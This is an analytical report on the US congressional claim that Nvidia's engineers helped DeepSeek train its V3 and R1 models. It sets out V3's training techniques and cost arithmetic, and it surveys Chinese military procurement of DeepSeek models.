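Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Reuters that China opposes moves to "overstretch the concept of national security or politicize trade and tech issues". He said he hoped the United States would help keep supply chains stable. In the statement Reuters published, he did not address whether Nvidia had helped DeepSeek or whether the PLA uses DeepSeek's models. Reuters asked DeepSeek for comment outside business hours in China and did not receive a response.

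Chinese commentators repeated the embassy's complaint in November 2026, when American officials were pressing Nvidia over its compliance with export rules. Experts quoted in the state-run Global Times article *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) said Washington was using the controversy around Huang as a pretext for controls it had long wanted. They also thought the pressure could speed China's move to domestic chips. Huang makes the same prediction, but their agreement adds little support for it because China wants the controls lifted and Nvidia wants to sell its chips.

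Beijing's conduct is more informative, and it complicates the prediction. In July 2025 China's internet regulator suggested that the H20 might have a back door, which Nvidia denied. Two sources told Reuters that officials later cautioned Chinese companies against buying the H20 and two other Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market. By then the US government was allowing H20 sales again. American controls may have hastened the move to domestic chips, but China was also pursuing it as its own policy.

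### The points in dispute

Moolenaar does not accuse Nvidia of breaking the law, and Huang accepts that chip sales need limits and strong licensing rules. They and their allies still disagree on these points:

1. Moolenaar credits Nvidia's engineers with major gains in DeepSeek's training efficiency, while the "ordinary business" defence treats their work as the routine support a chipmaker gives its customers.
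2. Nvidia says China's military has no need of American technology, and Moolenaar says it has already benefited from that technology through DeepSeek's models.
3. The administration and Nvidia believe that the Commerce Department can pick out safe commercial buyers, whereas Moolenaar believes that in China nobody can reliably tell them from military ones.
4. Huang and Sacks argue that selling China a chip below the best holds Huawei back, and Moolenaar answers that it strengthens China while Huawei catches up anyway.
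5. Moolenaar wants federal rules on the use of Chinese AI models in the United States, while Huang defends open models as important to American innovation, without saying in his Senate statement whether he includes Chinese ones.

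## What the quoted Nvidia records show

There is very little public evidence that Nvidia's engineers made DeepSeek's training more efficient. Moolenaar quotes about 50 words from Nvidia in his letter, in fragments of at most 11 words, and the House Select Committee on China published the letter without the underlying records. Two of the fragments concern training, and both appear word for word in a paper DeepSeek had put online more than a year earlier.

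### DeepSeek's own words

Moolenaar wrote that, according to Nvidia's records, the company's "technology development personnel" had helped DeepSeek achieve major gains in training efficiency through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". In the introduction to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek credits V3's low training costs to "our optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". The phrase Moolenaar quoted is identical to DeepSeek's wording after "our", including the commas.

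He also wrote that internal reporting at Nvidia boasted that "DeepSeek-V3 requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". DeepSeek had already published the same words, including the abbreviation "2.788M", as the second half of a sentence in its paper's abstract.

Nvidia's text almost certainly derives from DeepSeek's, either directly or through a draft, a slide or a summary, because two people reporting the same figure independently would be very unlikely to choose the same 11 words. It is possible that Nvidia staff wrote the sentence first and DeepSeek adopted it for its abstract, but no public evidence suggests this.

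In DeepSeek's paper, "co-design" means designing several things together so that each suits the others, which one company can do alone. For example, DeepSeek wrote its software for passing data between servers to fit both the model's structure and the wiring of its own cluster. Moolenaar uses the term right after stating that Nvidia's staff helped, so a reader can easily take it to mean that the two companies designed something together.

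Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) presented the phrase as Nvidia's description of how DeepSeek's R1 model achieved its performance. The Reuters report in The Standard quoted Moolenaar's sentence in full and did not mention DeepSeek's paper.

### Two explanations for the match

Somebody at Nvidia may simply have been summarising the paper. Nvidia employees had good reason to tell colleagues what a customer had achieved on the H800, particularly after Nvidia's share price fell in January 2025, and a summary would naturally repeat the most striking number in the abstract. If that is what happened, the two quotations are not evidence either way on whether Nvidia contributed to the result.

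Alternatively, Nvidia's engineers may have worked with DeepSeek and borrowed its published wording when they reported on the project. People often do this when they write up joint work, and if the engineers had promised DeepSeek confidentiality, they would have had another reason to use only what it had already made public. In that case, Nvidia would have helped DeepSeek, but the quotations would not describe that help.

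The choice between these explanations depends heavily on the word "helped", which is Moolenaar's own and not a quotation. It deserves some weight because he attributed the statement to records his committee held, and because he was writing to a cabinet secretary about a company that could contradict him. But the committee's paraphrases have strayed from their sources before, as in its April 2025 press release on DeepSeek's censorship.

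Moolenaar's description of the help also grows stronger within a single paragraph. He writes in the heading that Nvidia "enabled" frontier performance, then that its staff "helped", and finally that its support "allowed" DeepSeek to get near-frontier performance from the H800. "Helped" is compatible with a small contribution, but "enabled" and "allowed" suggest that DeepSeek would have failed without Nvidia, and the quoted Nvidia records don't show that.

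Nvidia's response is weak evidence in Moolenaar's favour. If the quotations had come from DeepSeek's paper, pointing this out would have been an easy and embarrassing rebuttal, but Nvidia did not do so in its published statement. It may have had other reasons to avoid arguing over documents with the committee that held them.

Most plausibly, Nvidia's staff gave DeepSeek some technical help, as chipmakers do for large customers, and somebody then described V3's results in DeepSeek's words. If so, Moolenaar is right that Nvidia helped, but he has published no evidence that the help produced "major" gains.

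### Signs of outside help in DeepSeek's paper

DeepSeek claims the work as its own throughout the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. It describes HAI-LLM, the software framework that ran the training, as "crafted by our engineers from the ground up". An appendix headed "Contributions and Acknowledgments" lists people under research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance, but does not acknowledge anyone at Nvidia.

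This is weaker evidence against Nvidia's involvement than it may appear. The appendix gives no employers for the people it names, and customers rarely thank a supplier's support staff in a research paper. Both companies had a reason to keep quiet about any joint work on a chip that had come under US export controls. A company can also write a framework from scratch and later ask its chip supplier why part of it runs slowly.

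In the paper, DeepSeek cites a public Nvidia article on network performance and two of the company's open software libraries, Transformer Engine and CUTLASS. It credits the CUTLASS developers with a method it used to keep fast, low-precision arithmetic accurate. Nvidia therefore contributed to V3's efficiency in at least one sense, but through code that any developer could download.

In the same passage, DeepSeek reports a weakness it had observed in Nvidia's H800, which kept running totals to only about 14 bits in this kind of arithmetic. In a preliminary test on two random matrices, the maximum error was nearly 2%. DeepSeek noted that some software, including Nvidia's Transformer Engine, still used this limited precision by default. Engineers who worked closely with Nvidia might have learned of the limit from Nvidia without having to measure it. DeepSeek presents it as its own observation,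 which suggests that the two teams were not working closely on at least this point, though companies do not always publish what their suppliers tell them.

DeepSeek also suggested in the paper how chipmakers could design future hardware. This fits Nvidia's stated aim of improving its products, and the company could have talked to DeepSeek regularly for that reason alone. Records of such conversations would show "engagement" between the companies, but not that Nvidia had improved V3.

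### What a chipmaker's support engineers do

Engineers in Nvidia's Developer Technology group help outside developers run their software well on Nvidia chips. Moolenaar's phrase "technology development personnel" probably refers to this group or one like it.

The work usually starts with profiling, or recording how long each operation takes and when the chips sit idle. The engineers then look for the cause of the delay. A kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on a GPU, may use the chip's memory inefficiently, or thousands of chips may be waiting for data from neighbouring chips. The engineers can recommend a different setting or library, or rewrite the kernel. If the fault is in Nvidia's own software, they report it to the team responsible, and the fix may reach every other customer in the next release.

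"Technical support" can therefore mean anything from answering a question about documentation to writing code that a customer uses in its main training run. How much the help matters depends on which part of the run it speeds up. If Nvidia's engineers had doubled the speed of an operation that took a tenth of V3's running time, the whole run would have become 5% shorter. Without that speedup, V3 would have needed about 2.93 million GPU hours. The roughly 147,000 hours saved would have been worth about $290,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per hour.

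Help with communication between servers could have been worth far more. DeepSeek wrote that spreading V3 across servers made communication take about as long as computation. Running the two at the same time, instead of one after the other, can cut the total time by up to half. Help with this would also have done the most to undermine the export controls, because Nvidia had slowed the links between H800s to meet the US limits. "Major training efficiency gains" would be a fair description of such help, but DeepSeek says it designed the solution itself.

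Moolenaar does not say in his letter where Nvidia's help falls on this scale. He names no kernel, bug or measurement, and does not say how many engineers took part or for how long.

### Packaging DeepSeek as a product

The letter's other quotations from Nvidia about DeepSeek's models concern what happened after the models were finished. Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia had proposed "offering DeepSeek as an NVIDIA NIM". A NIM is a software package containing an AI model and the programs needed to run it on Nvidia's GPUs. A company that installs one can send questions to the model through a standard interface without configuring the software itself.

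In *DeepSeek-R1 Now Live With NVIDIA NIM*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Pounds publicly announced that developers could try R1 as a NIM on an Nvidia website. A downloadable version was to follow as part of Nvidia's paid software for businesses. He wrote that one server with eight H200s could run the full R1 model at up to 3,872 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

The announcement supports Moolenaar's statement that Nvidia helped distribute DeepSeek's models, and his concern that this made them easier to adopt. It has no bearing on whether Nvidia helped train them. R1 was already open-weight, so Nvidia could package it without DeepSeek's involvement, as it could any other model with a suitable licence.

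The post also shows what Nvidia stood to gain. Pounds stressed how much computing a reasoning model like R1 needs, then promoted Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for that work. Nvidia was now using R1, which had alarmed its investors, to argue that demand for its chips would grow.

### R1 as a programmer for Nvidia

Moolenaar also quoted Nvidia's materials as describing the use of R1 for "automatically generating GPU attention kernels without explicit programming". Attention is the operation a language model uses to calculate how relevant parts of a text are to each other. It accounts for much of the computing on long texts, so a faster attention kernel is valuable, but writing one takes even experienced engineers a long time.

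The wording is very close to that of a public post on Nvidia's developer site, *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling*. The post describes an experiment to "automatically generate GPU attention kernels" that worked "without any explicit programming". Nvidia's engineers prompted R1 to write a kernel and ran the result through a checking program on an H100. The program then generated a new prompt for R1 from its findings. The engineers ran this loop for a fixed time and found that 15 minutes produced an improved attention kernel.

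NVIDIA also tried the method on KernelBench, a set of GPU programming problems from Stanford University. The resulting kernels gave numerically correct results on all of the easiest problems and 96% of those at the next level. The company said some were better than kernels that skilled engineers had optimised.

In this experiment, DeepSeek's model helped Nvidia's engineers, so it is not evidence that Nvidia helped DeepSeek. Moolenaar used it to argue that Nvidia was embedding Chinese models in its "development pipeline". Nvidia called the work an experiment in a new research area and said it needed more work to get consistent results. The company may have gone further in private, but the quoted words add nothing to what is in the post.

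Moolenaar attributed this quotation to "NVIDIA's own materials" but the claim about training to "NVIDIA records". So he may have been quoting a public document alongside the ones Nvidia gave the committee.

### The wrong model and the wrong year

Moolenaar introduced his quotations by writing that Nvidia's support had let DeepSeek "dramatically improve R1". But the 2.788 million GPU hours were used to train V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2.664 million of them went to the main training on text, 119,000 to teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 to the final adjustments. The total excludes the further training that DeepSeek used to turn V3 into R1, a reasoning model. Training V3 in fewer GPU hours did reduce the total computing needed to produce R1, but Moolenaar quoted nothing about how R1 itself was trained or improved.

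Reuters reported that the documents "cover Nvidia activities from 2024", but DeepSeek did not release R1 until January 2025. The V3 paper partly explains this discrepancy. DeepSeek wrote that it had used one of its R1 models to improve V3's reasoning, so some version of R1 existed inside the company in 2024. Nvidia's engineers could have known about it if they were working with DeepSeek.

That does not explain the reference to the "open-source DeepSeek-R1 model", which Moolenaar also quotes. Nobody outside DeepSeek could download R1 before its release, so Nvidia almost certainly wrote those words in 2025. News of the kernel experiment also dates from that year. *DeepSeek-R1 Enhances GPU Kernel Generation with Inference Time Scaling* (Pinkston, 2025) covered it on February 13. Either the letter draws on material outside the set Reuters described, or "from 2024" meant from 2024 onwards.

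The date matters most for the sentence about GPU hours. DeepSeek published its paper in the last days of December 2024, so if Nvidia's version dates from January 2025 or later, it could easily be a summary by someone who had never dealt with DeepSeek. Anyone writing it in November must have seen unpublished work, which would be strong evidence of close contact between the companies. DeepSeek was already preparing the paper by then, since the paper cites an Nvidia software page accessed on November 19.

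### Which documents would settle it

The most useful document would be the internal report containing the two phrases about training, with its date, author and surrounding paragraphs. A few more sentences would probably show whether the phrases describe Nvidia's work or DeepSeek's. The committee could release them with any trade secrets blacked out.

To establish how much Nvidia contributed, the committee would need records of the support itself:

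- emails and meeting notes between Nvidia's engineers and DeepSeek from before V3's training ended
- any code that Nvidia's staff wrote or changed for DeepSeek, with evidence that DeepSeek used it in the training run
- measurements of the same software before and after Nvidia's changes
- Nvidia's records of the staff time it spent on DeepSeek, compared with the time it spent on other customers of similar size

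The comparison with other customers would also show whether the support was "standard", as Moolenaar wrote. Public contributions by Nvidia's engineers to DeepSeek's software would be useful evidence only if they were made before the training run ended. After V3 and R1 became famous, Nvidia had good reason to make them run well on its chips, but that work could not have affected how DeepSeek trained them.

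Moolenaar has since had the chance to question Nvidia's leaders about this under oath. He and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the full transcripts of their December 2026 interviews with Huang and Teter. The Select Committee on the CCP highlighted six excerpts from Huang's interview, none of which concerns DeepSeek. *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the statement that accompanied Teter's transcript, focuses on Megaspeed, the Singapore-based customer. In it, the chairmen also accuse Nvidia of helping Alibaba and other Chinese companies negotiate the security conditions for H200 chips, but they do not mention the help they say it gave DeepSeek.

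## Where DeepSeek-V3's training efficiency came from

DeepSeek has published enough about V3's engineering to narrow down what Nvidia's staff could have contributed. The model was cheap to train mainly because it does about a tenth as much arithmetic per token as a conventional model of similar quality. That saving comes from the model's design, to which a chipmaker could contribute little. Nvidia could have helped much more with the software that kept the H800s busy despite the heavy data traffic this design creates.

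### What Nvidia took out of the H800

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, lists two cuts Nvidia made to the H100's design to comply with the export rules. Nvidia reduced the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need but language models do not. It also reduced the bandwidth of NVLink, the connection between the eight GPUs in a server, from 900 gigabytes per second to 400.

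Nvidia made the H800 almost as fast as the H100 at AI calculations. In a benchmarking guide, Nvidia gives the H100's peak as 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training, and 1,979 trillion in the 8-bit format FP8. Zhao and colleagues report that each H800 sustained 385 trillion operations per second while training V3, or 38.94% of its BF16 peak, which implies that the H800 has the same BF16 peak as the H100.

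The H800's reduced links also did not affect the network between servers. DeepSeek fitted each server with eight cards for InfiniBand, a fast data-centre network, at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second each. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on unrestricted H100s, and its GPUs were also linked across servers at 400 gigabits per second, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Even the reduced NVLink was faster, carrying 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, of which DeepSeek could use about 160.

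In tensor parallelism, a popular way of dividing up a model, several GPUs share each large multiplication and exchange partial results at every layer. Meta did this across the eight GPUs in each server, but Zhao and colleagues write that DeepSeek avoided it in training because it was inefficient at the H800's slower NVLink speed. DeepSeek had to save memory in other ways, such as recalculating some intermediate results when it needed them again instead of storing them.

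Export controls also seem to have limited the number of chips DeepSeek used. Its network design could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but the company deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

### Fewer calculations for each token

In a standard "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters among many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and picks the best matches. The model can therefore store a great deal without using all of it for each token.

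V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the dimensions that explain the difference. Of the model's 61 layers, 58 each contain one shared expert, which every token uses, and 256 others, from which a router selects eight for each token. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. The selectable experts in all 58 layers hold about 654 billion parameters, which leaves 17 billion that every token uses. The eight experts selected in each layer add about 20 billion.

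Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For V3 that comes to about 220 billion operations per token, plus the attention calculations. Zhao and colleagues put the total at 250 billion, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest dense model of 2024.

The mixture-of-experts design predates V3. Other researchers had published large models of this kind years earlier, and DeepSeek's own V2, released in May 2024, had 236 billion parameters and used 21 billion per token. Meta considered the approach for Llama 3 but chose a dense model to make training as stable as possible. DeepSeek reports that V3's training was still stable and that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

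A mixture-of-experts model wastes GPU time if the router sends too much work to a few experts, because the other GPUs must wait for the ones holding those experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler method, adding an adjustable bias to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raised that of underused ones by the same amount. The bias affects which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get.

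### Moving tokens between servers

Because each token requires so little arithmetic, moving the data becomes the main problem. DeepSeek spread each layer's 256 experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers. At each of the 58 expert layers, the GPUs had to send every token to its chosen experts and then collect the results, so communication took about as long as computation.

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit laboratory, met the same problem when it first tried to train such models on software built for dense ones. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) reports that training slowed as researchers added experts, even though the useful work per token hardly changed. A sparse design therefore saves GPU hours only if the software can run it efficiently.

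DeepSeek began with the model's design, limiting the router to sending each token to at most four servers. Without this limit, a token whose eight experts sat in eight different servers would have crossed the InfiniBand network eight times. With it, each chosen server received one copy of the token, which NVLink passed to the right GPUs inside. NVLink was about 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand in practice, so a token could reach an average of 3.2 experts per server without extra delay.

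This is the clearest case of co-design in V3. DeepSeek accepted a router that can't always choose the eight best experts because the restriction suits the wiring of its cluster.

DeepSeek also wrote its own kernels to move the data. An H800 has 132 processors, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them for communication. Separate groups of threads on these processors sent data over InfiniBand, forwarded it to NVLink and received it, and the software resized each group as the load changed. DeepSeek wrote some of the instructions in PTX, Nvidia's low-level programming language, and customised them so that the traffic would interfere less with calculations on the other 112 processors. It didn't consider this an ideal use of the chip, and asked hardware makers to build separate circuits for communication.

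The communication still took time, but DeepSeek overlapped most of it with computation using a scheduling method called DualPipe. DeepSeek split V3's layers into 16 stages on different GPUs. Each batch of text goes forward through the stages to produce predictions, then backward to produce corrections to the model. DualPipe feeds in batches from both ends of the sequence of stages and pairs one batch's forward pass with another's backward pass, so the GPUs can compute for one batch while the network delivers tokens for the other.

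Pairing the batches also reduces the idle time while the line fills and empties. In a common older schedule, the idle time is (P − 1)(F + B), where P is the number of stages and F and B are the times one stage needs for a forward and a backward pass. For DualPipe, it is (P/2 − 1)(FB + B − 3W), where FB is the time for a paired forward and backward pass, and W is the time for the part of the backward pass that calculates changes to the parameters.

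Suppose that a forward pass takes one unit of time, a full backward pass two, the weight-gradient part of the backward pass one, and an overlapped forward and backward pass three. With 16 pipeline stages, the older 1F1B schedule leaves each GPU idle for 45 units, and DualPipe for 14. ZB1P, which other researchers had already published, would leave it idle for 15. DualPipe therefore helped V3 mainly by running communication at the same time as computation.

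Zhao and colleagues published timings for the full cluster. One training step covered about 63 million tokens and took 19.9 seconds. The GPUs spent about 14 of those seconds on paired forward and backward work and about two idle in the pipeline.

### Arithmetic in eight bits

DeepSeek ran most of V3's large multiplications in FP8, an eight-bit number format. Eight-bit numbers take half the memory of 16-bit ones, and the H800 can in theory multiply them twice as fast. But eight bits can represent at most 256 different values, so rounding errors are much larger and can add up until training fails.

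Software normally reduces these errors by multiplying a whole matrix by one scaling factor, chosen so that the largest number just fits the FP8 range. If one number is unusually large, this scaling shrinks the others towards zero, where they lose most of their precision. DeepSeek used a separate factor for every 128 numbers in the data passing through the model and for every 128-by-128 block of parameters, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group.

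DeepSeek also had to work around the H800 keeping running totals to only about 14 bits. Each number in a matrix product is a sum of many smaller products, often thousands. After every 128 of them, DeepSeek's kernel moved the partial sum out of the chip's fast matrix units and added it to a more precise 32-bit total (FP32) elsewhere on the chip. It applied the scaling factors at the same point, so the finer scaling added little time. DeepSeek kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and the attention calculations, at higher precision throughout.

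DeepSeek tested the method on two smaller models, training each in both FP8 and BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion and was trained on 0.9 trillion. The loss, a measure of prediction errors, of each FP8 model stayed within 0.25% of its BF16 counterpart's. This is good evidence that the method works at large scale, although DeepSeek reported no BF16 run at V3's full size. In another test, DeepSeek used the coarser 128-by-128 blocks for one type of data in the backward pass, and training of the 16-billion-parameter model broke down after around 300 billion tokens.

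DeepSeek was the first to use FP8 for a large model with published weights, according to Zhao and colleagues. But other developers had probably already used it for leading models. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* (SemiAnalysis, 2025) that the leading American laboratories had trained in FP8 "for some time". Nvidia's public software also supported FP8 training before V3.

### Savings that come after training

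Another of V3's well-known techniques, multi-head latent attention, mainly reduces the memory needed to run the finished model. A language model writing an answer stores data about every earlier token to avoid recalculating it. Latent attention compresses that data into a much smaller set of numbers. V3 stores about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. The technique also saves a little memory during training, but it accounts for very little of the low GPU-hour count.

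DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of one. This was meant to teach the model more from the same text, so it improves the model's quality rather than reducing the training hours per token. When generating text, the model can draft the extra token and then check it. Zhao and colleagues found that the model kept 80% to 90% of these drafted tokens and generated text 1.8 times as fast.

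### From GPU hours to $5.576 million

DeepSeek reports that V3 needed 180,000 H800 GPU hours for each trillion tokens of training text. It used 14.8 trillion tokens:

180,000 × 14.8 = 2.664 million GPU hours

On 2,048 GPUs, that takes about 1,300 hours, or 54 days. The later stages bring the total to 2.788 million GPU hours, or $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster, so this is an estimate of the rental cost, not the amount DeepSeek paid.

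These figures are consistent. At 250 billion operations per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens requires about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in 2.664 million GPU hours, each chip would have to sustain about 386 trillion operations per second, almost exactly the speed Zhao and colleagues measured. That speed is also normal for this generation of chips, since Meta reached 380 to 430 trillion with Llama 3.1 405B.

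All of these numbers come from DeepSeek. Outsiders can calculate the operations per token from the published model, but they cannot check the amount of training text that way. If it was 14.8 trillion tokens, DeepSeek did not need a hidden stock of better chips to train V3 in the time it reported.

### Comparison with Llama 3.1

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model is a useful comparison because Meta published similar details about it and trained it on a similar amount of text. Training took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s, according to Meta's model card.

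| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training text (tokens) | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Operations per token | 2,448 billion | 250 billion |
| Operations in main training | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Operations per second per GPU | 380–430 trillion | 385–432 trillion |
| GPU hours | 30.84 million | 2.788 million |

Llama took about 11 times as many GPU hours. It needed 9.8 times as many operations per token and saw 5% more text, which together account for a factor of 10.3. The factor left over is only about 1.07. The speed of the chips explains none of it, since an H800 training V3 did about as much useful work per second as an H100 training Llama. (The lower figure for V3 leaves out attention calculations that efficient software can skip, and the higher one includes them.)

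The two models performed similarly on their makers' own tests. On MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, V3 scored 88.5 and Llama 88.6. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, V3 did better, with 59.1 against 51.1. However, V3's GPU hours do not include the training of R1, the model DeepSeek used to improve V3's reasoning.

Llama is also an easy model to beat on efficiency. Meta released it five months earlier and had chosen a simple design over one that needed less computing. According to Patel and colleagues, estimates at the time suggested that the computing needed for a given level of ability fell by a factor of four each year, or about 1.8 over five months. V3 was still well ahead of Llama after allowing for this trend, but the comparison is weak evidence of how it stood against the best American companies, which did not publish such figures.

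The leftover factor of 1.07 understates the importance of the software work. V3 ran mostly in FP8, which has twice the peak speed of BF16, but still only matched what Meta got from BF16 because the overhead of a sparse model offset FP8's speed advantage.

Without that work, training could have taken up to four times as long, by a rough calculation. Communicating and computing in turn could have as much as doubled the time, and using BF16 throughout could have doubled it again, for a total of about 10.7 million GPU hours. Llama would then have needed only about three times as many hours as V3. The true effect was probably smaller, because FP8 speeds up only some operations and standard methods would have overlapped some communication with computation.

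### Where Nvidia's engineers could have helped

V3's techniques differ a great deal in how much a chipmaker could have added to them.

| Technique | Main benefit | Room for a chipmaker's help |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | About a tenth of the operations per token | Little: model design |
| Load balancing by bias | Evenly busy GPUs | Little: model design |
| Predicting two tokens | More learning from the same text | Little: model design |
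| Latent attention | Less memory in use | Little: model design |
| Four-server limit | Less traffic between servers | Some: a design choice based on the wiring |
| DualPipe | Hidden communication | Some: scheduling |
| Communication kernels | Faster transfers on few processors | A lot |
| FP8 multiplication | Up to double speed | A lot |

If Nvidia's staff had done all the work in the lower half of the table, they could have cut GPU hours by up to a factor of about four. No public evidence suggests that they did. Advice on a few kernels is a more realistic form of help, and it might save several per cent of GPU hours.

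In 2025 Zhao and colleagues described the chip's imprecise running totals in more detail than the V3 report had, including the layout of the 22-bit registers. DeepSeek could have learned this from Nvidia or from more testing, but in either case V3 was already finished.

DeepSeek had also done such work before. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 paper with "Software-Hardware Co-Design" in its title, about one of the company's earlier clusters. They credit V3's FP8 software to "deep collaboration between our infrastructure and algorithm teams", both at DeepSeek.

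Chipmakers sometimes improve the performance of DeepSeek's models considerably, though the public examples involve running finished models rather than training them. According to SemiAnalysis, a team at AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, "massively improved" the speed of DeepSeek's V4 on AMD chips within a month of the model's release in 2026. Nvidia's own software for running models did not work well with V4 at first, despite the company's knowledge of its chips. SemiAnalysis staff wrote a fix for part of the software, which Nvidia's engineers then adopted.

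### What the headline cost leaves out

DeepSeek wrote in its report that the $5.576 million covered only V3's official training and excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one feature to see how much it matters.) Many news reports in January 2025 left out that caveat.

The cost of experiments like the FP8 tests adds up quickly. A model of V2's size needs about 155 billion operations per token, so training one twice on 0.9 trillion tokens for a single comparison would take about 200,000 GPU hours at the speed of the V3 run. At DeepSeek's assumed price, that would cost $400,000, or 7% of the headline figure.

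In written testimony to the House science committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen said that the figure left out "hundreds of experiments", so it was unfair to compare it with the hundreds of millions of dollars that American companies spend on developing a model. He also said it excluded the final adjustments after the main training. That is not quite right, because the figure includes $10,000 for the GPU hours DeepSeek used on them.

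The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's full spending comes from Patel and colleagues. At the end of January 2025, they put its total server investment at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating the servers at $944 million. They also made the much safer claim that its hardware spending was "well higher than $500M".

These are one firm's estimates from the time, and the public part of its analysis does not show how it reached them. They also measure something different from DeepSeek's figure, since a company can own $1.6 billion worth of servers and use a small part of them for two months to train one model. Patel and colleagues acknowledged that V3 was an impressive result and compared the $6 million figure to quoting the price of one component as the cost of a whole product.

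Some of the omitted spending matters for judging Nvidia's role. Patel and colleagues say that latent attention alone took a team several months to develop. If Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek run its experiments faster, the benefit would not appear in V3's GPU-hour count, though it could have led to a better model. Moolenaar does not claim that Nvidia helped with these experiments, and the figure he quotes covers only the official training.

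### How the methods have spread

DeepSeek later published its communication kernels as DeepEP and its FP8 multiplication software as DeepGEMM. Anyone with suitable chips can now use much of the work that Nvidia might have helped with in 2024. Patel and colleagues had expected Western laboratories to copy DeepSeek's improvements "almost immediately".

Tao and colleagues used the Allen Institute's new training software to train sparse models of up to 1.2 trillion parameters on as many as 512 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips. In a short test with DeepEP's second version, they reached 2.38 trillion parameters. They also used an 8-bit format in which small blocks of numbers share a scaling factor, much as in V3. Nvidia's newer chips support this format directly, so it no longer needs a software workaround. Nvidia didn't take the idea from V3, because it had announced that support before DeepSeek published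 its V3 report.

Tao and colleagues tested two schemes for running communication and computation at the same time and adopted neither. Communication and computation could slow each other down by more than the overlap saved. Their chips have faster links than the H800, which probably left less waiting time for overlap to save. DeepSeek's approach may therefore have helped more on restricted chips than it would on others.

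DeepSeek has kept most of V3's design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on the next generation, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion per token. The model balances the load among experts in almost the same way as V3, and DeepSeek built the new training software on V3's. But the company has dropped the limit on how many servers a token can reach, and reorganised how it divides work among GPUs to keep training efficient without that limit.

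V4 also has a new kernel that splits the experts into small groups and does the calculations for one group while the data for the next is still arriving. In tests of the finished model on Nvidia and Huawei chips, the kernel ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good software without this overlap.

DeepSeek also calculated how fast a chip's links need to be. For the larger V4 model, each gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to hide the communication for 6.1 trillion operations per second. At the computing speed V3 reached on the H800, that comes to about 63 gigabytes per second, slightly more than one InfiniBand card provides and far less than the H800's reduced NVLink. *DeepSeek-V4* argues that faster links bring little benefit beyond that point. If this is right, the US's 2022 limit on link speed was a weak way to hold back developers of sparse models, whether or not Nvidia helped them.

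## Chinese military and police use of DeepSeek, and the chips behind it

Parts of the PLA almost certainly use DeepSeek's models, at least in military hospitals. The evidence for their use in weapons and command systems is weaker, consisting mostly of purchase requests, patents, research papers and suppliers' advertising. None of the published studies identifies a live operation in which the PLA used DeepSeek. The State Department says DeepSeek itself supports the military but has not published its evidence.

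In his letter, Moolenaar relied for this part of his case on two Washington think tanks, the FDD and the Jamestown Foundation. Georgetown University researchers and two House committees have since reported many more purchase requests, but little about what the PLA did with the systems it asked for.

### What the PLA has asked for

PLA units use a public procurement website to post notices of what they want to buy. Companies bid, and the unit may award a contract. The winner delivers a system, which the unit tests before deciding whether to put it into service. A purchase can fail at any of these steps, so a notice shows only that one unit wanted to buy the system it describes.

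*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report from the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in procurement documents from the PLA and China's defence industry by late May 2025. Some documents contained more than one reference, so the number of documents is lower. The earliest reference dated from February, within weeks of R1's release. DeepSeek came up far more often than Alibaba's Qwen models or the ChatGLM models from Zhipu, another Chinese AI company.

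In October, the Jamestown study *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents over six months that explicitly requested tools based on DeepSeek's models. The website carries about 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months, so even a hundred such documents would be about one in 45,000. That share is a poor measure of DeepSeek's importance, because an army buys far more food and spare parts than AI, and secret purchases would not appear on a public site.

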